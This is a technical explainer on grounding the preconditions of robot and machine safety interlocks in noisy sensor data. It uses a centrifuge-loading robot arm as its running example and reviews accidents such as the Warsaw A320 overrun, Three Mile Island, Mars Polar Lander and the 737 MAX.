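# Grounding Action Preconditions in Noisy Sensor Data for Safety Interlocks

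## What is a safety interlock, and what does it mean to ground a precondition?

A safety interlock is a mechanism that prevents an action unless stated conditions hold. A familiar example is the interlock on a machine guard. According to OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, when a worker opens or removes the guard, the power shuts off or disengages, the moving parts stop, and the machine cannot start again until the guard is back in place. Putting the guard back should not restart the machine. It only allows the machine to run, and someone still has to start it.

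Some machines stay dangerous after the power goes off because their heavy parts keep moving. For these machines, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the international standard on interlocking devices for guards, defines a stronger arrangement called guard locking, which keeps the guard closed and locked until the risk has ceased.

Software can do the same job. Many automated systems contain a planner, a component (often an AI model) that proposes actions, and a gate, which allows or blocks each one. If the planner proposes putting a certain tube in a certain slot, the gate looks up the action's preconditions, the conditions that must be true before it may start, and passes the command to the motors only if all of them hold. This is still an interlock, but it has more conditions to check and usually a much less direct connection to what they describe. A simple guard switch touches the guard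 itself, while a software gate may depend on a camera, a speed estimate and a database entry from ten minutes ago.

### Preconditions and the world model

The usual way of writing preconditions in AI goes back to STRIPS, a planning program from the Stanford Research Institute for a robot that moved around and pushed boxes. *STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) describes each action by a precondition and two lists of effects. The precondition for pushing an object from place m to place n is that the robot and the object are both at m. The delete list holds the facts that may stop being true (robot at m, object at m), and the add list holds those that become true (robot at n, object at n). Each fact is a predicate, a true-or-false statement about named objects, such as open(lid).

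STRIPS tests a precondition against a world model, which is a set of logical formulas in the computer's memory. An action is applicable if a theorem prover can derive its precondition from those formulas. The test does not check whether the formulas match the robot's surroundings. Fikes and Nilsson asked readers to distinguish the operator, which changes the model during planning, from the action routine, which moves the robot.

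An earlier technical note, *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970), explains how the program updates its model when the robot acts. The description of each action lists only the relations that the action affects, and the program assumes that all the others still hold. This saves a great deal of searching and works well as long as only the robot changes anything in the room. If a person carries a box away, the model still shows the box where the robot left it.

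Later planners added a second convention. Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018), in *From Skills to Symbols*, describe what is now the classical form, in which a state is a list of the predicates that are true and the planner takes every other predicate to be false. This is the closed-world assumption. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, illustrated it with an airline database. If the database has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse, a user may conclude that the flight does not go there. The conclusion is safe because an airline lists all its flights. Reiter noted that leaving negative facts implicit "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented", and that the convention is not permissible where that knowledge has gaps.

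Suppose a robot's safety system records hand_in_workspace when a camera program detects a hand in the workspace, and records nothing otherwise. Under the closed-world assumption, an empty record means that no hand is there. But no laboratory has a complete record of hands. The record is also empty when someone has unplugged the camera, when the hand is behind the lid, and when the detection program crashed a minute ago. In each of these cases, the empty record lets the arm move.

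For a condition phrased the other way round, the same assumption errs on the safe side. If the gate requires lid_open and the record is empty, lid_open counts as false and the gate blocks. So one repair is to store no_hand_in_reach as a positive fact that some component has to assert. That is worth doing, but it can fail quietly. If the component asserts no_hand_in_reach whenever its detector finds nothing, the closed-world assumption has only moved from the database into the detector. The component needs positive evidence of absence. A light curtain, a row of light beams across an opening, provides some: a beam that arrives shows both that its path is clear and that the lamp works. (The original STRIPS was stricter here than its successors. Its theorem prover could not derive the absence of a hand from silence, so an action with that precondition would have been inapplicable.)

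### What grounding means here

Grounding a predicate means connecting it to measurements, so that its truth value follows the state of the world. Konidaris and colleagues give a precise version. A symbol is the name of a test τ and of the set of states that pass it:

Z = {s ∈ S | τ(s) = True}

Here S is the set of all possible states. For lid_open, Z contains every state in which the lid counts as open. Somebody has to draw the boundary between open and closed because, as Konidaris and colleagues point out, it is not a property of the world as the robot senses it. For example, a lid at 40 degrees is probably not open for an arm that comes in from above.

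A gate cannot apply this definition directly, because the test τ takes the true state s as input and the gate has only readings z, which depend on s and also on noise, delay and faults. In practice, a predicate evaluator computes a different test, e(z). The evaluator is the code, circuit or model that turns measurements into a truth value. The grounding is good to the extent that e(z) agrees with τ(s).

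The word "grounding" also has an older, philosophical use. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how the meaning of symbols could be intrinsic to a system "rather than just parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He compared the problem to learning Chinese from a Chinese/Chinese dictionary alone, where every definition leads only to more meaningless symbols. Roboticists have since borrowed the name for a more practical problem. In *From Theory to Practice*, Jain, Long and colleagues (2025) use it for the difficulty of associating symbols with real objects and actions, and they list inaccurate sensors and changed surroundings among the causes of failed robot tasks.

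A safety gate can work without an answer to Harnad's question. A lid switch needs no understanding, because the engineers who wired it supply the meaning of its two output levels. Understanding would not be enough anyway, since a person who knows what "open" means can still misjudge a particular lid in bad light. The engineering question is whether the truth value matches the world closely enough, at the moment of action, to act on. Part of Harnad's argument still applies. He answered the claim that symbols need only be connected to the world "in the right way" by saying that it badly underestimates how hard it is to pick out the things symbols refer to. A switch is often enough to detect an open lid, but hands are harder to detect because they can be gloved, half hidden and at any angle.

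### A robot arm and a centrifuge

Take a robot arm that loads a sample tube into a laboratory centrifuge, a machine that spins tubes fast enough to separate their contents. Safety guidance from the University of Aberdeen (2022) warns that an unbalanced rotor can break and severely injure anyone in the same room, and requires an interlock that keeps the lid shut while the rotor moves. In the style of STRIPS, the loading action looks like this:

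```
load(tube, slot)
  precondition: lid_open, rotor_stopped, slot_empty, no_hand_in_reach
  delete list:  slot_empty
  add list:     tube_in_slot
```

If the lid were closed, the arm would drive the tube into it. If the rotor were moving, it would tear the tube out of the gripper. If the slot were full, the arm would break both tubes, which might contain infectious material. The last condition protects people from the arm.

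One of the four, rotor_stopped, needs its own sensor even if the lid is designed to open only when the rotor is at rest, because lid_open does not always imply rotor_stopped. The manual for Sigma's 2-16KC centrifuge describes such a lid, but it also describes an emergency release that opens the lid during a run, after which the motor switches off and the rotor slows down without a brake. Some small machines have no lid lock. IEC's *Safety requirements for electrical equipment for measurement, control, and laboratory use* (2020), a committee draft of the international standard for laboratory centrifuges, permits centrifuges that meet a list of limits to use a device that only cuts the motor power. The limits include a top speed of 3,600 revolutions per minute and a rotor that stays visible under the closed lid. Where the rotor may still be turning fast when someone can reach it, the draft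 specifies a warning label, which a robot can't rely on.

Locks also break. Hettich's *Urgent Safety Notice* (2026) warned owners of the ROTOFIX 32 A that the lid lock on some units may fail and the lid may open during a run. The notice covers machines from three years of production. An open lid is therefore decent evidence, but not proof, that the rotor has stopped, so the gate has to check the rotor separately.

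### From the rotor to the decision

The condition rotor_stopped depends on the rotor's speed and on someone's choice of how slow counts as stopped. The IEC draft keeps the lid locked until the rim of the rotor moves at no more than 2 metres per second, which is about 150 revolutions per minute for a rotor 250 millimetres across. That limit governs when the lid may unlock, but a gripper lowering a tube into a particular slot needs the slot to be still. If the robot's software reads the centrifuge's "lid may open" signal as rotor_stopped, the robot could try to insert the tube while the rotor is still turning, even though the signal is correct by its own definition.

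Suppose the sensor sits on the motor shaft and emits one pulse per turn. If the pulses stop, the rotor may have stopped or a wire may have broken. Even a working sensor measures the shaft, while the condition concerns the rotor. ISO describes the same gap for guards. An actuator, such as a magnet on the guard, carries the guard's state to the switch, and the switch's output signals the state of the actuator. If someone tapes a spare magnet to the switch, the output will signal that the guard is closed even when it is open. The StatSpin Express 4 centrifuge was recalled over an equivalent problem. The trade site EE World reported that its rotor could break away from the motor and strike a safety microswitch, which then failed to shut the machine down.

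The controller then turns pulses into a state estimate, which is its best guess at the state of the world given its sensors and model. Suppose it treats 0.3 seconds without a pulse as zero speed. Below 200 revolutions per minute, the pulses come more than 0.3 seconds apart, so the estimate can drop to zero while the rotor is still turning at almost that rate. A longer wait fixes this but delays every estimate. Checking the signals helps with other faults. In the Sigma machine, a microprocessor monitors standstill, and a system check tests whether the sensor signals are plausible. Such a check could detect a speed sensor that sends no pulses while the motor is drawing full current.

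The evaluator turns the estimate into a truth value, using anything from a single comparison to a vision model. The threshold may be wrong, missing data may default to "true", or the result may be about the wrong object, such as slot 3 when the arm is heading for slot 4.

The last step is the decision, where the gate joins the four truth values with "and" and allows the action if the result is true. This step can still fail if a value is out of date, for example because a hand arrived between the check and the movement. It can also fail if nobody thought to list a necessary condition, or if the relay that should hold back the arm sticks.

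### False accepts and false blocks

These failures cause two kinds of error. In a false accept, the condition is false but the evaluator returns true (τ(s) = False, e(z) = True), so the gate may allow a dangerous action. In a false block, the condition is true but the evaluator returns false, so the gate stops a safe action.

Suppose someone has used the emergency release, so the lid is open while the rotor coasts at 150 revolutions per minute. The slot is empty and nobody is near. The evaluator, with its 0.3-second rule, outputs "true" for rotor_stopped. All four of the gate's inputs are now true, so it allows the action, and the arm lowers a tube into a moving rotor. The gate's code contains no mistake, and a mathematical proof could confirm that it implements the rule. But that proof would not show that the truth values in memory match the actual state of the rotor.

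Because the preconditions are joined by "and", a single false block is enough to stop a safe action, but a single false accept leads to a dangerous one only if the other three values also come out true. This gives limited protection, because checking the lid doesn't correct a wrong answer about the rotor, and a planner tends to propose loading a tube when everything else is ready.

A false accept can lead to someone losing a hand, while a false block usually just delays the job until a technician walks over and restarts it. But setting every threshold to lean heavily towards blocking can make the machine less safe, because people work around machines that stop for no visible reason. ISO's standard devotes a clause to reducing the motivation to defeat interlocks in foreseeable ways, such as with adhesive tape, coins or spare actuators. If a technician tapes the lid sensor so that it always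 signals "open", the interlock will produce a false accept whenever the lid is closed.

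## How does a sensor reading become true or false?

An engineer can build an evaluator for lid_open by putting a switch on the hinge, by measuring the lid's angle and comparing it with a threshold, by estimating the lid's position in space and testing whether it leaves the arm's path clear, or by training a classifier on pictures of open and closed lids. The software can also skip the measurement and use a record that the robot opened the lid a minute ago. The gate receives the same "true" in every case, but each kind of evaluator tends to make different errors.

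### Switches and thresholds

A lid switch has a threshold built into its hardware. Its contacts close at a certain lid angle, and the lid counts as open on one side of that angle and closed on the other. Random error is small, so a wrong reading usually means that a part has broken or come loose, or that someone has taped the switch down.

With a measured quantity, noise matters as well. Suppose the lid counts as open above 80 degrees, and a sensor on the hinge estimates the angle with a Gaussian error whose standard deviation is 3 degrees. The evaluator outputs "true" when the estimate exceeds a threshold c. For a true angle θ, the chance of that is

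P(e = True) = 1 − Φ((c − θ) / 3)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With c = 80, a lid at 70 degrees causes a false accept only if the estimate is more than 3.33 standard deviations too high, which happens in 0.04% of readings, or about one in 2,300. At 78 degrees, two-thirds of a standard deviation is enough, and 25% of readings give the wrong verdict. At 85 degrees the lid is open, and 4.8% of readings cause a false block.

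Raising c makes false accepts rarer and false blocks more common. The definition of "open" stays at 80 degrees throughout, and the last three columns give the chance of a wrong verdict:

| True angle | Correct verdict | c = 80 | c = 83 | c = 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70° | not open | 0.04% | 0.0007% | 0.000005% |
| 78° | not open | 25% | 4.8% | 0.4% |
| 85° | open | 4.8% | 25% | 63% |

How far to raise the threshold depends on how serious each error is, but a good hinge removes most of the tradeoff between them. If the lid can rest only fully closed or at 100 degrees, a threshold of 86 wrongly blocks an open lid about once in 650,000 readings.

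The smallest of these numbers are not very reliable, because a Gaussian describes only the ordinary jitter of a healthy sensor. If the sensor slips by 15 degrees on its shaft, every reading is 15 degrees off, and such a slip probably happens more often than once in 20 million readings.

### Flicker near the threshold

A gate rarely takes only one reading. Suppose it takes ten a second, with independent errors, and lets the arm start at the first "true". With the lid at 78 degrees and c = 80, the chance of a false accept within one second is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. The verdict also switches between true and false while the lid stands still, so the arm may start, stop and start again.

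One remedy is hysteresis, which makes the threshold depend on whether the predicate is currently true or false. *From the real-world to its qualitative representation* (Steinbauer, Weber and Wotawa, QR 2005 workshop) applies it to soccer-playing robots. With a threshold t and a margin h, the predicate inReach(ball) becomes true when the measured distance falls below t − h and stays true until the distance reaches t + h. Without the margin, noise can make a goalkeeper repeatedly start and stop moving toward the ball when its distance is close to t.

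To measure the effect, they placed a robot 4.8 metres from a goal and recorded its camera's distance estimates for 30 seconds at a time. Nothing moved, so a perfect evaluator would have given the same verdict throughout. In the late afternoon, when the light was worst, the 735 estimates had a standard deviation of 385 millimetres and a range of 1,403 millimetres. With a plain threshold, the verdict changed 61 times. It changed 17 times when h was one standard deviation, 11 times when h was a third of the range, and not at all when h was half the range.

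The last result follows from arithmetic, because when h is half the range, the gap between the two switching points is as wide as the whole spread of the readings, so the readings can't cross it in both directions. Hysteresis also makes a verdict more stable but doesn't correct it. The estimates averaged 5.2 metres, 40 centimetres too far, so with a threshold of 5 metres the evaluator could have settled on the wrong answer.

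A hysteresis band slows some reactions, and in a gate it matters which ones. A band centred on 80 degrees, say from 74 to 86, would keep lid_open true while the lid sank to 74. Putting the whole band above the boundary is safer, so that the verdict becomes true at 92 degrees and false again at 86. If the lid opens at 20 degrees a second, permission then comes 0.3 seconds later than with a single threshold at 86, and withdrawal comes no later. Steinbauer and colleagues point out that a long list of predicates can have the same truth values whether every measurement is at the near edge of its band or the far edge, although the physical situations may differ a great deal. With bands centred on their limits, four preconditions could all remain "true" after each measurement had drifted a little past its limit.

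Mechanical contacts bounce for a few milliseconds when they close, so a debouncing circuit ignores a change until the new level has lasted for a set time. A stability window applies the same rule to a computed predicate. In *Closing the Loop in Humanoid VLA*, Ren, Ge and colleagues (2026) build one into POT-VLA, a control system for a humanoid robot. Each predicate specifies a type (such as containment), the objects concerned, a comparison operator, a threshold, and the window over which the result must stay stable. The task definition and the robot's calibration fix the thresholds and windows, and the learned part of the system does not change them. The paper gives no values for either. If an object is hidden, or its record is unstable or has low confidence, the result is normally "uncertain", and the robot looks again.

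Requiring n readings taken T seconds apart delays the verdict by at least (n − 1)T seconds, so five readings at ten per second add 0.4 seconds. If errors are independent, a lid at 78 degrees has a 0.1% chance of passing five readings in a row. But if the lid stays at that angle for a minute while the gate keeps checking, the chance that it passes five in a row at some point is more than a third. Errors are also rarely independent, because the same reflection may spoil all five images.

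A window of several readings can also delay a stop. If the system has to detect a hand in five frames before no_hand_in_reach turns false, the arm keeps moving for the 0.4 seconds those frames take. A gate should therefore require several readings to allow an action but only one to block it, even though this produces more false blocks.

### Geometric tests

Many preconditions concern the relation between two objects. In *Differentiable SpaTiaL* (2026), a paper on robot manipulation, closeTo(i, j) holds when

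dist(i, j) ≤ ε

where dist is the shortest distance between any point of one object's shape and any point of the other's, and ε is a fixed tolerance. Touch(i, j) holds when the gap between them is zero to within a tolerance. To apply such a test, the evaluator first estimates each object's pose (its position and orientation), places a stored shape there, and then measures the distance between the shapes.

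The final comparison uses an ordinary threshold, so its result can flicker when the estimate is close to that threshold. Errors in the pose are more typical. If someone knocks the camera and shifts its view by 5 millimetres, every estimate shifts too. Windows and hysteresis don't correct this, because the readings are consistent with one another. The stored shape can also be wrong, for instance when a laboratory changes to tubes with taller caps.

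A geometric test also needs a detected object to measure. If no_hand_in_reach means "every detected hand is at least 50 centimetres from the arm", a hand that the detector misses leaves the condition true, just as under the closed-world assumption.

Ren and colleagues tested what such checks add. On four difficult tasks, with 40 trials for each version of the system, the plain robot succeeded 15 times. Adding geometric checks and local recovery raised this to 22. Feeding the movement model 3D records of the objects instead gave 31 successes, and combining the two gave 34. The checks therefore helped, though less than the object records did. But a trial could count as a success only if its final geometric predicates held, so a false accept at the end could pass for a success, and the counts don't measure how often the checks are wrong.

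### Trained classifiers

Some conditions are hard to write as a distance. A classifier can learn them from labelled examples, so nobody has to define what an open drawer looks like. Migimatsu and Bohg (2021), in *Grounding Predicates through Actions*, get most of the labels without labelling images by hand. For example, in a video labelled "picking a cup up", the hand does not hold the cup at the start and does hold it at the end. They wrote the preconditions and effects of about 170 everyday actions once, then used them to label 132,853 videos of people handling objects. They estimate that this takes four working days, compared with 690 for the same labels by hand. Each action provides labels for only about a quarter of the possible facts in an image, because its description covers only what is relevant to the action.

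The loss from incomplete labels seems small. In a simulated grid world, where the true state was known, classifiers trained on 10,000 partly labelled actions reached an F1 score of 0.96, against 1.00 with complete labels. (F1 combines precision, the share of "true" verdicts that are right, with recall, the share of true cases that the classifier finds.)

On the real videos, the better of their two training methods reached an overall F1 score of 0.92, but that figure mostly reflects common, easy predicates such as visible. The average over the 35 predicates was 0.65, and scores were lower for the ones a centrifuge loader needs. Precision and recall were 0.63 and 0.54 for open, and 0.45 and 0.72 for empty. If a gate used these classifiers for lid_open and slot_empty, and its laboratory resembled the test videos, 37% of its "lid open" verdicts and 55% of its "slot empty" verdicts would be wrong.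 Migimatsu and Bohg do not propose this use. They acknowledge that predicates learned from general videos may not suit specialised tasks where accuracy is critical, and suggest using their method to label new data for those tasks.

Classifiers tend to fail on scenes unlike their training data. If a laboratory replaces a white lid with a transparent one, a hinge sensor is unaffected, but a classifier trained on white lids may misclassify the new one, and its confidence scores can stay as high as before.

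### Values carried forward from earlier actions

Sometimes no sensor measures the condition. Migimatsu and Bohg note that robots often execute symbolic plans without visual feedback, so a robot cannot detect that it has failed to open a drawer. It still records the drawer as open, because the action's add list includes that fact. In the centrifuge, an unload action would add slot_empty for the tube's slot. If the tube jams and the gripper comes up without it, the record still lists the slot as empty, and the next loading action drives a second tube into the first.

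A system often has to carry values forward, since objects do not vanish when something hides them. *Maintaining a Reliable World Model using Action-aware Perceptual Anchoring* (Liang, Choi and Kwok, 2021) uses the robot's actions to decide where hidden objects are. After the robot inserts a plug into a case, the system records the plug as attached and moves its recorded position along with the case. The system assumes that objects do not move on their own or jump between frames, and that a real object shows up in several consecutive frames.

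They tested it on 1,371 synthetic videos of a small golden ball moving about, sometimes hidden behind or under other objects. The score was the overlap between the predicted and true outlines of the ball. When another object was carrying the ball, the system scored 68%, against 56% for a neural network built for the task and 52% for a simple rule. It did worse when the ball moved on its own while hidden, which breaks the first assumption. The videos came with correct annotations of each action, so the test does not show what happens when an insertion fails and the plug falls on the floor.

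### Updating a belief with each reading

A Bayes filter combines memory with measurement. Instead of a truth value, it stores a belief b, the probability that the predicate is true given the readings so far. Each cycle has two steps. The first allows for changes since the last reading:

b⁻ = b(1 − d) + (1 − b)u

Here d is the chance that a true predicate has become false in the meantime, and u is the chance that a false one has become true. The second step takes in the new reading z by Bayes' rule:

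b = P(z | true) b⁻ / [P(z | true) b⁻ + P(z | false)(1 − b⁻)]

Suppose the belief that slot 3 is empty is 0.90. Between observations, an empty slot has a 2% chance of being filled and a full one has a 1% chance of being emptied. Accounting for these possible changes lowers the belief to 0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.883. A classifier then outputs "empty", which it does for 95% of empty slots and 10% of full ones. The new belief is 0.839 / (0.839 + 0.012), or about 0.986. If the classifier had output "full", the belief would have dropped to 0.30.

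If the camera fails after the "empty" reading, only the first step runs, and the belief falls from 0.986 to 0.81 in ten cycles. Carrying a value forward without measurement is the special case where d and u are both zero, so the belief never falls.

The gate still needs a yes or no for each precondition. In *REBA*, Sridharan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) describe a robot architecture that treats highly likely statements (for example, those with a probability above 0.9) as certain when it plans at the level of rooms and objects. They warn that in many systems, wrongly committing to such a statement can lead to irrecoverable failures. Their own planner can revise its conclusions when later observations contradict them, but those observations may come too late for a gate. The uncertainty ignored by rounding also accumulates across preconditions. If four independent preconditions each pass at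 just over 0.9, the chance that all four hold may be as low as 66%.

In *Symbolic State Estimation with Predicates for Contact-Rich Manipulation Tasks*, Migimatsu, Lian and colleagues tested a Bayes filter on a robot that plugs in connectors. The usual method in such work is a hand-tuned threshold. For example, a robot lowers a mug until it senses a force above 2 newtons, then opens its gripper. If noise pushes the reading above 2 newtons in mid-air, the robot drops the mug. The Bayes filter instead estimates the probability of each of five states: the plug is above the surface, on it, aligned with the hole, in the hole, or fallen. It combines the outputs of nine classifiers, four using motion and force and five using camera images.

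The filter uses held-out data to learn which outputs each classifier tends to produce in each state, rather than treating an output as a probability. If a classifier's outputs cluster around 0.4 when its predicate is true and scatter widely when it is false, an output of 0.4 is evidence that the predicate is true, even though a cut-off at 0.5 would label it false.

The data came from 120 runs on eight plugs and pegs. The filter identified the state correctly 92% of the time with both force and camera classifiers, compared with 86% with either kind alone and 72% with hand-tuned thresholds. Combining them helps because force signals cannot show whether the plug has fallen or the robot is still searching for the hole, and camera images look almost the same before and after the plug lines up. In tests on the robot, it completed 43 of 60 insertions with the filter and 22 with the hand-tuned thresholds.

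Adding sensors did not always help, however. When Migimatsu and colleagues trained on seven of the tasks and tested on the eighth, force and motion data alone reached 87%, images alone 45%, and the combination 80%. The filter weights each classifier by its past reliability, which was no longer a good guide for images of an unfamiliar plug. It also multiplies the probabilities as if the classifiers' errors were independent in each state, although one bad image can cause errors in all five camera classifiers at once.

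### Checking the right object

Everything so far assumes that the reading comes from the object in the precondition, but the camera may have been pointed at slot 4 instead of slot 3. Coradeschi and Saffiotti (2000), in *Anchoring Symbols to Sensor Data*, named this problem anchoring, which they defined as creating and maintaining the correspondence between symbols and the sensor data that refer to the same physical objects. They divided it into finding an object, tracking it, and reacquiring it after losing sight of it.

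*Semantic Relational Object Tracking* (Persson, Zuidberg Dos Martires and colleagues, 2019) shows how a system decides whether it has seen an object before. The system compares each new detection with its stored objects on category, colour, size, position and time since the last sighting, and gives each comparison a score between 0 and 1. A rule combines the five scores, and a threshold determines whether they count as a match. Persson and colleagues trained the rule on 5,400 examples of human judgements, including cases where an identical copy of a known object entered the scene. Anchoring, the process of linking detections to stored objects, is therefore another evaluator that can produce false accepts.

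Centrifuge slots are hard to tell apart because they all look alike. Slots 3 and 4 share the same category, colour and size, so the system can distinguish them only by position. The position score is e raised to minus the distance, so if the distance is in metres, the scores of two slots 4 centimetres apart differ by only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The rotor also turns, so after a run slot 4 may stop exactly where slot 3 was, and a system that relies on position will swap them without detecting the error. A printed number beside each slot or an index mark on the rotor solves this far more simply than a better matching rule.

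Ren and colleagues address a related fault, in which a robot acts on one record of an object and checks its work against another. POT-VLA gives each object a role, such as target or destination, and uses the same record for moving and checking. For the loading arm, this would ensure that the slot it checks is the slot it fills. But if the record for "slot 3" describes slot 4, the arm will both check and fill slot 4. It puts the tube safely into an empty slot, but the rotor may be out of balance.

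### Predicates that nobody defined

People chose the meanings of all the predicates discussed so far, but some recent systems invent their own predicates. *STRIPS-WM* (Ajith and Chamzas, 2026) describes a system that learns only from images taken before and after numbered actions. The system groups the images into states. A solver then gives each state a row of bits, and each action a set of preconditions and effects on those bits, so that they reproduce the recorded transitions. For a simulated dinner table with 101 states, the system produced 35 unnamed predicates.

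The predicates work well for planning. Within the 101 states, an image classifier recovered the bits with 100% accuracy, and 99.7% when the experimenters disturbed the camera and the objects. But when a bad placement left an object between two of the regular positions, the readings became unreliable and the robot could not recover.

How the system learns preconditions matters more for safety. If an action never appears in the data for a state, the system treats it as probably impossible there, although Ajith and Chamzas acknowledge that it may not have been tried. Among models that fit the data equally well, the solver chooses the one with the fewest effects, then the fewest preconditions. If no hand came near the arm during data collection, the model can fit the data without a bit for hands, so no action will have a precondition about them.

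Language models can give predicates some human meaning. *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents UniPred, in which a language model proposes which actions switch a predicate on or off. A classifier then learns any visual distinction that changes in that pattern, without labeled truth values. A search keeps the predicates that help a planner efficiently reproduce the demonstrated plans. One learned predicate, P_toy_table_0, must be false for every toy before the robot wipes the table. It presumably means "on the table", but training rewards only the pattern of changes, so another property that changed at the same moments in the demonstrations would have scored equally well.

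This makes it hard to audit a gate. To test lid_open, an inspector sets the lid at 70, 78 and 85 degrees and compares the output with a protractor reading. An invented predicate has no τ(s) to compare with e(z), so a false accept is undefined. The inspector can guess a meaning, change one thing in the scene at a time and see when the bit flips, but success confirms the guess only for the scenes tested. The inspector can also test the whole gate by setting up dangerous situations and checking that it blocks, but this catches only the missing conditions that the inspector thinks of. It is simpler to leave invented predicates to the planner, where an error mostly results in a bad plan, and to build the gate from conditions that a person can measure independently.

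## How have wrong precondition checks contributed to accidents?

In several well-known accidents, a person at the scene could have checked the decisive condition by looking: whether an aircraft was on the ground, a valve was shut, or a school bus had its lights flashing. The control logic either relied on something slightly different or had the right measurement but lost it before making the decision.

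### A proxy for the condition: Warsaw, 1993

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320, landed at Warsaw in heavy rain and ran off the end of the runway, killing two of the 70 people on board.

After landing, an airliner raises wing panels called ground spoilers to reduce lift and opens its thrust reversers to direct engine thrust forward. Either can be disastrous in the air. In 1991, a reverser deployed on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 as it climbed, and all 223 people on board died. The A320 had an interlock to prevent deployment in flight. Its precondition was, in effect, on_ground, which the aircraft inferred from its landing gear. The spoilers would extend only if each of the two main legs carried at least 6,300 kilograms, or if the wheels on both legs were turning faster than 72 knots. The reversers would deploy only if both legs carried that load, whatever the wheel speed.

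The crew had been warned of wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, and flew the approach about 20 knots faster than normal. They did not react to a tailwind, and they banked slightly to the right to counter a crosswind. The right leg touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, but the left leg did not register contact until nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. Both tests were false until then because each required both legs. Once the left leg took its load, the spoilers rose within about two seconds and the reversers reached full power within five. The wheel brakes took about four seconds to start working because they depended on the wheels spinning, and the wheels spun up slowly on the wet runway. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres beyond it.

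In this accident, a false block did the harm. The block was partly self-sustaining because the wings were still producing lift, which kept weight off the landing gear legs, and the spoilers that would have destroyed that lift could not deploy until the legs carried enough weight. The pilots could not override the lock.

The interlock was only one of several causes. Investigators criticised the crew for landing fast and long with a tailwind when they could have gone around. But the interlock's logic also used up 755 metres of runway. Airbus later lowered the required load to about 2 tonnes per leg, which moved the threshold closer to the condition it is meant to detect. A leg hanging in the air carries no load, so the change probably did little to weaken protection against deployment in flight.

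### A command mistaken for a state: Three Mile Island, 1979

On 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to release it. When the pressure had fallen, the control system cut power to the solenoid, the electromagnet that operated the valve, and a lamp on the control panel went out. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but it had stuck open. The lamp showed only whether the solenoid had power, so a dark lamp meant that the valve had received the command to close.

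In STRIPS terms, the panel displayed the action's expected effects (its add list) as if they had happened. Recording slot_empty while a jammed tube is still in the slot is the same mistake.

At the next step, the operators, rather than an automatic gate, decided whether to cut back the emergency cooling water. This was safe only if the reactor already had enough water. They judged that from the level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling system, with the relief valve at its top. Because steam and water were escaping through that valve, the level rose while the reactor lost coolant. The stuck valve had therefore made two pieces of evidence unreliable, and the operators throttled the pumps.

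A third piece of evidence, the hot pipe downstream of the valve, correctly indicated that coolant was flowing through it. But the valve had been leaking for weeks, so the operators were used to high temperatures there and discounted them. More than two hours passed before someone closed a backup valve. The presidential commission found that over a third of the coolant had escaped by then. About half of the core melted, although little radiation got out and nobody died at the plant. US nuclear rules now require a direct indication of relief-valve position in the control room.

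### A stored transient: Mars Polar Lander, 1999

NASA's Mars Polar Lander was supposed to shut off its descent engines when it touched the ground. Each of its three legs had a magnetic sensor, and a touchdown signal from the sensors started the engine shutdown, according to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*. NASA lost contact with the lander on 3 December 1999. JPL, which managed the mission, examined premature engine shutdown among many other possible failures in its *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000).

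The probable sequence began about 1,500 metres up, when the lander's folded legs sprang into position. The jolt could make a sensor signal contact for a few hundredths of a second or less. Engineers knew about this, and the system's requirements barred the use of touchdown data until the lander was close to the surface. But the software started sampling the sensors earlier, to keep the processor's load steady, and stored any touchdown signal. About 40 metres above the ground, the software enabled the shutdown logic. Because the stored value was already "true", the engines stopped. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions* reported that the engines shut down at about 130 feet and that the lander crashed at about 50 miles an hour.

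The software had a stability window that required two consecutive readings. At 100 readings a second, a false signal had to last only about a hundredth of a second to pass, and in tests most of the signals from leg deployment lasted long enough. A longer window would have helped, but the more basic fault was that the software kept a reading from one phase of the descent into another. Clearing the stored value when the logic became active would have prevented this.

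A test before launch could have exposed the problem. Warwick reported in FlightGlobal that the touchdown sensors were wired incorrectly during testing, which hid the false signals, and that engineers did not repeat the test after correcting the wiring. The Los Angeles Times reported that NASA had fixed the problem on a later lander.

This explanation is still an inference, because the lander had no radio link to Earth during its descent. The testimony describes "compelling evidence" for the shutdown but notes that no flight data confirm it. Investigators could reproduce the fault on the ground, but they could not show that it destroyed the lander.

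### A single source: the Boeing 737 MAX

The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killed 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

MCAS was meant to act when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was too high. A vane on each side of the nose measured that angle, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. Indonesian investigators found that the vane MCAS was using on the Lion Air aircraft, which mechanics had fitted the day before, read about 21 degrees too high. The evaluator therefore returned "true" for nose_too_high although the aircraft was flying normally. The pilots trimmed the nose back up more than 20 times, and after each correction MCAS could act again.

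Averaging or waiting can't correct a steady error like this one, but comparing the reading with the other vane's could have revealed it. In the revised design, software compares the two vanes, and MCAS stays off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. MCAS can act only once each time the angle rises too high, and the pilots can always overpower it with the control column.

With two sensors, a comparison can detect that one is wrong but can't identify which. The revised MCAS deals with this by doing nothing, which is acceptable because the crew can fly the aircraft without it. A function that must keep working after a disagreement needs a third measurement or some other way to find the faulty one. (Standards for functional safety set out when such redundancy is necessary.)

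### A software fault: the Therac-25

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, causing deaths and serious injuries (Leveson and Turner, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, 1993).

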